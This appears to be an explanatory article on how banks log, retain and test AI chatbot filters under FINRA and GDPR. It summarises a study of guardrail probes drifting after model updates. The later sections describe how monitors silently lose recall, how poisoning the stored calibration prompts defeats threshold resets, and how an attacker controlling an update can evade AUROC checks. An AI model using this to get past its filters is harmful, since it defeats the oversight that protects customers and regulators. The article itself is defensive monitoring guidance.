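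*AI Prompts and Responses*, by Diamond and Sheridan, gives arguments for and against treating prompts as business communications, mainly when employees use a chatbot at work. The argument against is that a prompt resembles a search query or a spreadsheet command, which people don't normally treat as a communication, and that a prompt about compliance paperwork may not concern the firm's "business as such". The argument for is that prompts go to an outside company whose staff may be able to read them, and that the exchange can reveal how carefully the firm did its work. Relying on the words "as such" is risky. In February 2026, a broker-dealer called Arete failed to persuade a federal court that the phrase was too vague to enforce.

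The rules are much clearer for an assistant that talks to customers. Diamond and Sheridan point out that FINRA holds firms responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI generates them. FINRA's *Communications with the Public* tells firms that use generative AI for investor chatbots to supervise those communications and retain the chat sessions. Plyler (2025), in *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI*, adds that the output may count as correspondence, retail communication or institutional communication, depending on who receives it, and that each type has its own review and retention duties.

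A rule about sent communications may not cover the blocked answer in the log entry, because the bank never sent it. But a cautious firm would keep the answer because it shows how the bank supervises its assistant, which is close to Diamond and Sheridan's argument for keeping such material.

FINRA's advice on logs goes further than these duties but isn't binding. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, suggests that firms consider storing prompts and outputs, recording which model version they used and when, and having people check outputs regularly. FINRA published its 2027 report on 7 December 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) states that a quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. For AI agents, the new report suggests detailed activity logs, clear authority to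 shut an agent down, and no access to trading or payment systems. None of these suggestions mentions a score, threshold or rule version, so a firm could follow them closely and still be unable to reconstruct a filter's decision.

### The privacy cost

At 100,000 answers a day, five years of logs come to about 180 million entries. Customers tell a bank's assistant about debts, divorces and illnesses, and a clinic's logs would consist almost entirely of such personal details. A thief who copied the logs would have all of this information, already sorted by category.

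The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires firms to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it only as long as necessary. It also lets people ask for a copy of the data a firm holds about them. A customer's copy could well include the answer the bank blocked, and the bank should assume that customers may read its reviewers' notes.

A bank can sensibly store the filter's decisions separately from the customers' questions and the assistant's answers. The decision records hold scores, categories, versions and actions, which are enough to count flags and spot changes, and they contain little personal information once the bank replaces the customer's name with a code. The questions and answers can go into a second store that few people may open, with a deletion date set by the longest retention duty that applies. Software can mask names and account numbers before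 reviewers read a sample, but it should keep amounts and circumstances visible, because "€20,000" and "ten years" may be what makes an answer a personal recommendation.

The bank can delete a conversation without breaking a tamper-evident log if the log's chain contains only hashes. The remaining hashes will still match, although nobody can then check what the deleted text was. A short, predictable message is easy to identify from its hash by trying likely messages, so the bank should add a random string to each text before hashing it and delete the string along with the text.

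### When the rule, the model or the threshold changes

When the lawyers change the rule, the bank should first run the filter on the same stored answers with the old and new versions, and have officers read the answers that get different verdicts. If the new rule bans comparisons between funds and hardly any verdicts change, the filter is probably not applying the new sentence. The bank keeps the old version on file because the auditor has to judge answers from February by the rule in force at the time.

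A new model is harder to deal with because it can disrupt a filter that nobody has changed. The effect is most direct for a probe, whose score is computed from the assistant's internal numbers. Shire and Kim (2026) measured this effect in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then replaced the underlying model without changing the probes or thresholds.

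The study's 18 main comparisons come from 16 updates of public models. Nine mostly compared a raw model with a version trained to follow instructions, and the false positive rate at least doubled in eight of them. The other nine mostly covered updates to models that already followed instructions, which is closer to what a bank would experience. Among these, the rate at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The researchers also fed prompts to the models differently in the two groups, so the type of update may not explain the whole difference.

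These are the two most extreme cases, both from the Mistral 7B family:

| Update | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model to instruction-trained version | 1.01% to 15.12% | 39.6% to 79.1% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Instruction-trained version 0.1 to 0.2 | Down by about 95% | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

If the probe flagged too much, it would fill the bank's review queue within hours, so somebody would notice. If it missed more than half of what it should catch, that would be more dangerous, because the only visible sign would be fewer flags.

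AUROC, which depends on how the prompts rank and not on the threshold, hardly changed in either case. Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve and the threshold sits 2.33 standard deviations above their average, which flags 1% of harmless prompts. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the ranking stays the same, but the threshold now flags about 9%. Shire and Kim made advance predictions for 63 cases and found that changes in the average and spread of the harmless scores accounted for the new false positive rate, to within a factor of 1.5, in 90.5% of them. This held in 77.3% of the 22 cases where the rate had clearly moved.

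A vendor's assurance that accuracy "held up" after an update is of little use if it refers to AUROC. Across the layers of the models in the first group, a check based on AUROC detected only 1.9% of the cases in which the false positive rate had doubled or halved. Running stored harmless prompts through the new model and counting the flags detected 93.6% of these cases, and correctly showed no such change in 88.6% of the others.

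Fixing the threshold is just as simple. Shire and Kim recalculated it from 1,000 stored harmless prompts, which brought the false positive rate back to within 2% of its target. Recall doesn't necessarily recover, though. After the first Mistral update, the probe with its new threshold caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 39.6% originally.

The stored prompts then need protection. If the threshold is set to flag 1% of 1,000 harmless prompts, it sits near the tenth-highest score. When the researchers added ten harmful prompts with very high scores, the new threshold was higher than every harmless prompt's score, and the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. A bank could cause some of the same damage by letting a few violations into its file of permitted answers. Officers should check the highest-scoring items in that file before anyone resets the threshold.

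Shire and Kim also tested an attacker who controls the update. For one of three targeted categories of harm, the attack reduced detection in three of five attempts, and neither the AUROC check nor an estimate of the false positive rate revealed the drop. Scoring a secret set of labelled harmful prompts by category revealed it in all three attempts. The researchers designed that check after seeing the attack, and no attacker tried to evade it. Still, the result is a good reason for the bank to keep known violations of each kind and retest them all after an update.

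The study used open models with at most nine billion parameters, and its probes scored users' prompts, not assistants' answers. A bank that rents a model and uses a separate guard would have a slightly different problem. When the model changes, the guard receives different text, but its weights stay the same, so rescoring old answers would only reproduce the old scores. The bank therefore has to send its stored questions to the new model, have officers label the new answers, and measure the guard's recall and false positives on them.

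For the same reason, the bank should not let the supplier choose when the model changes. Many suppliers offer dated versions that stay fixed for a while. The bank can run the next version alongside the current one, log the filter's output for both, and switch when the results are acceptable. For the first few weeks after the switch, it should read more unflagged answers than usual. If the supplier won't fix a version, the bank's best chance of noticing a change is to send the model the same small set of questions every day.
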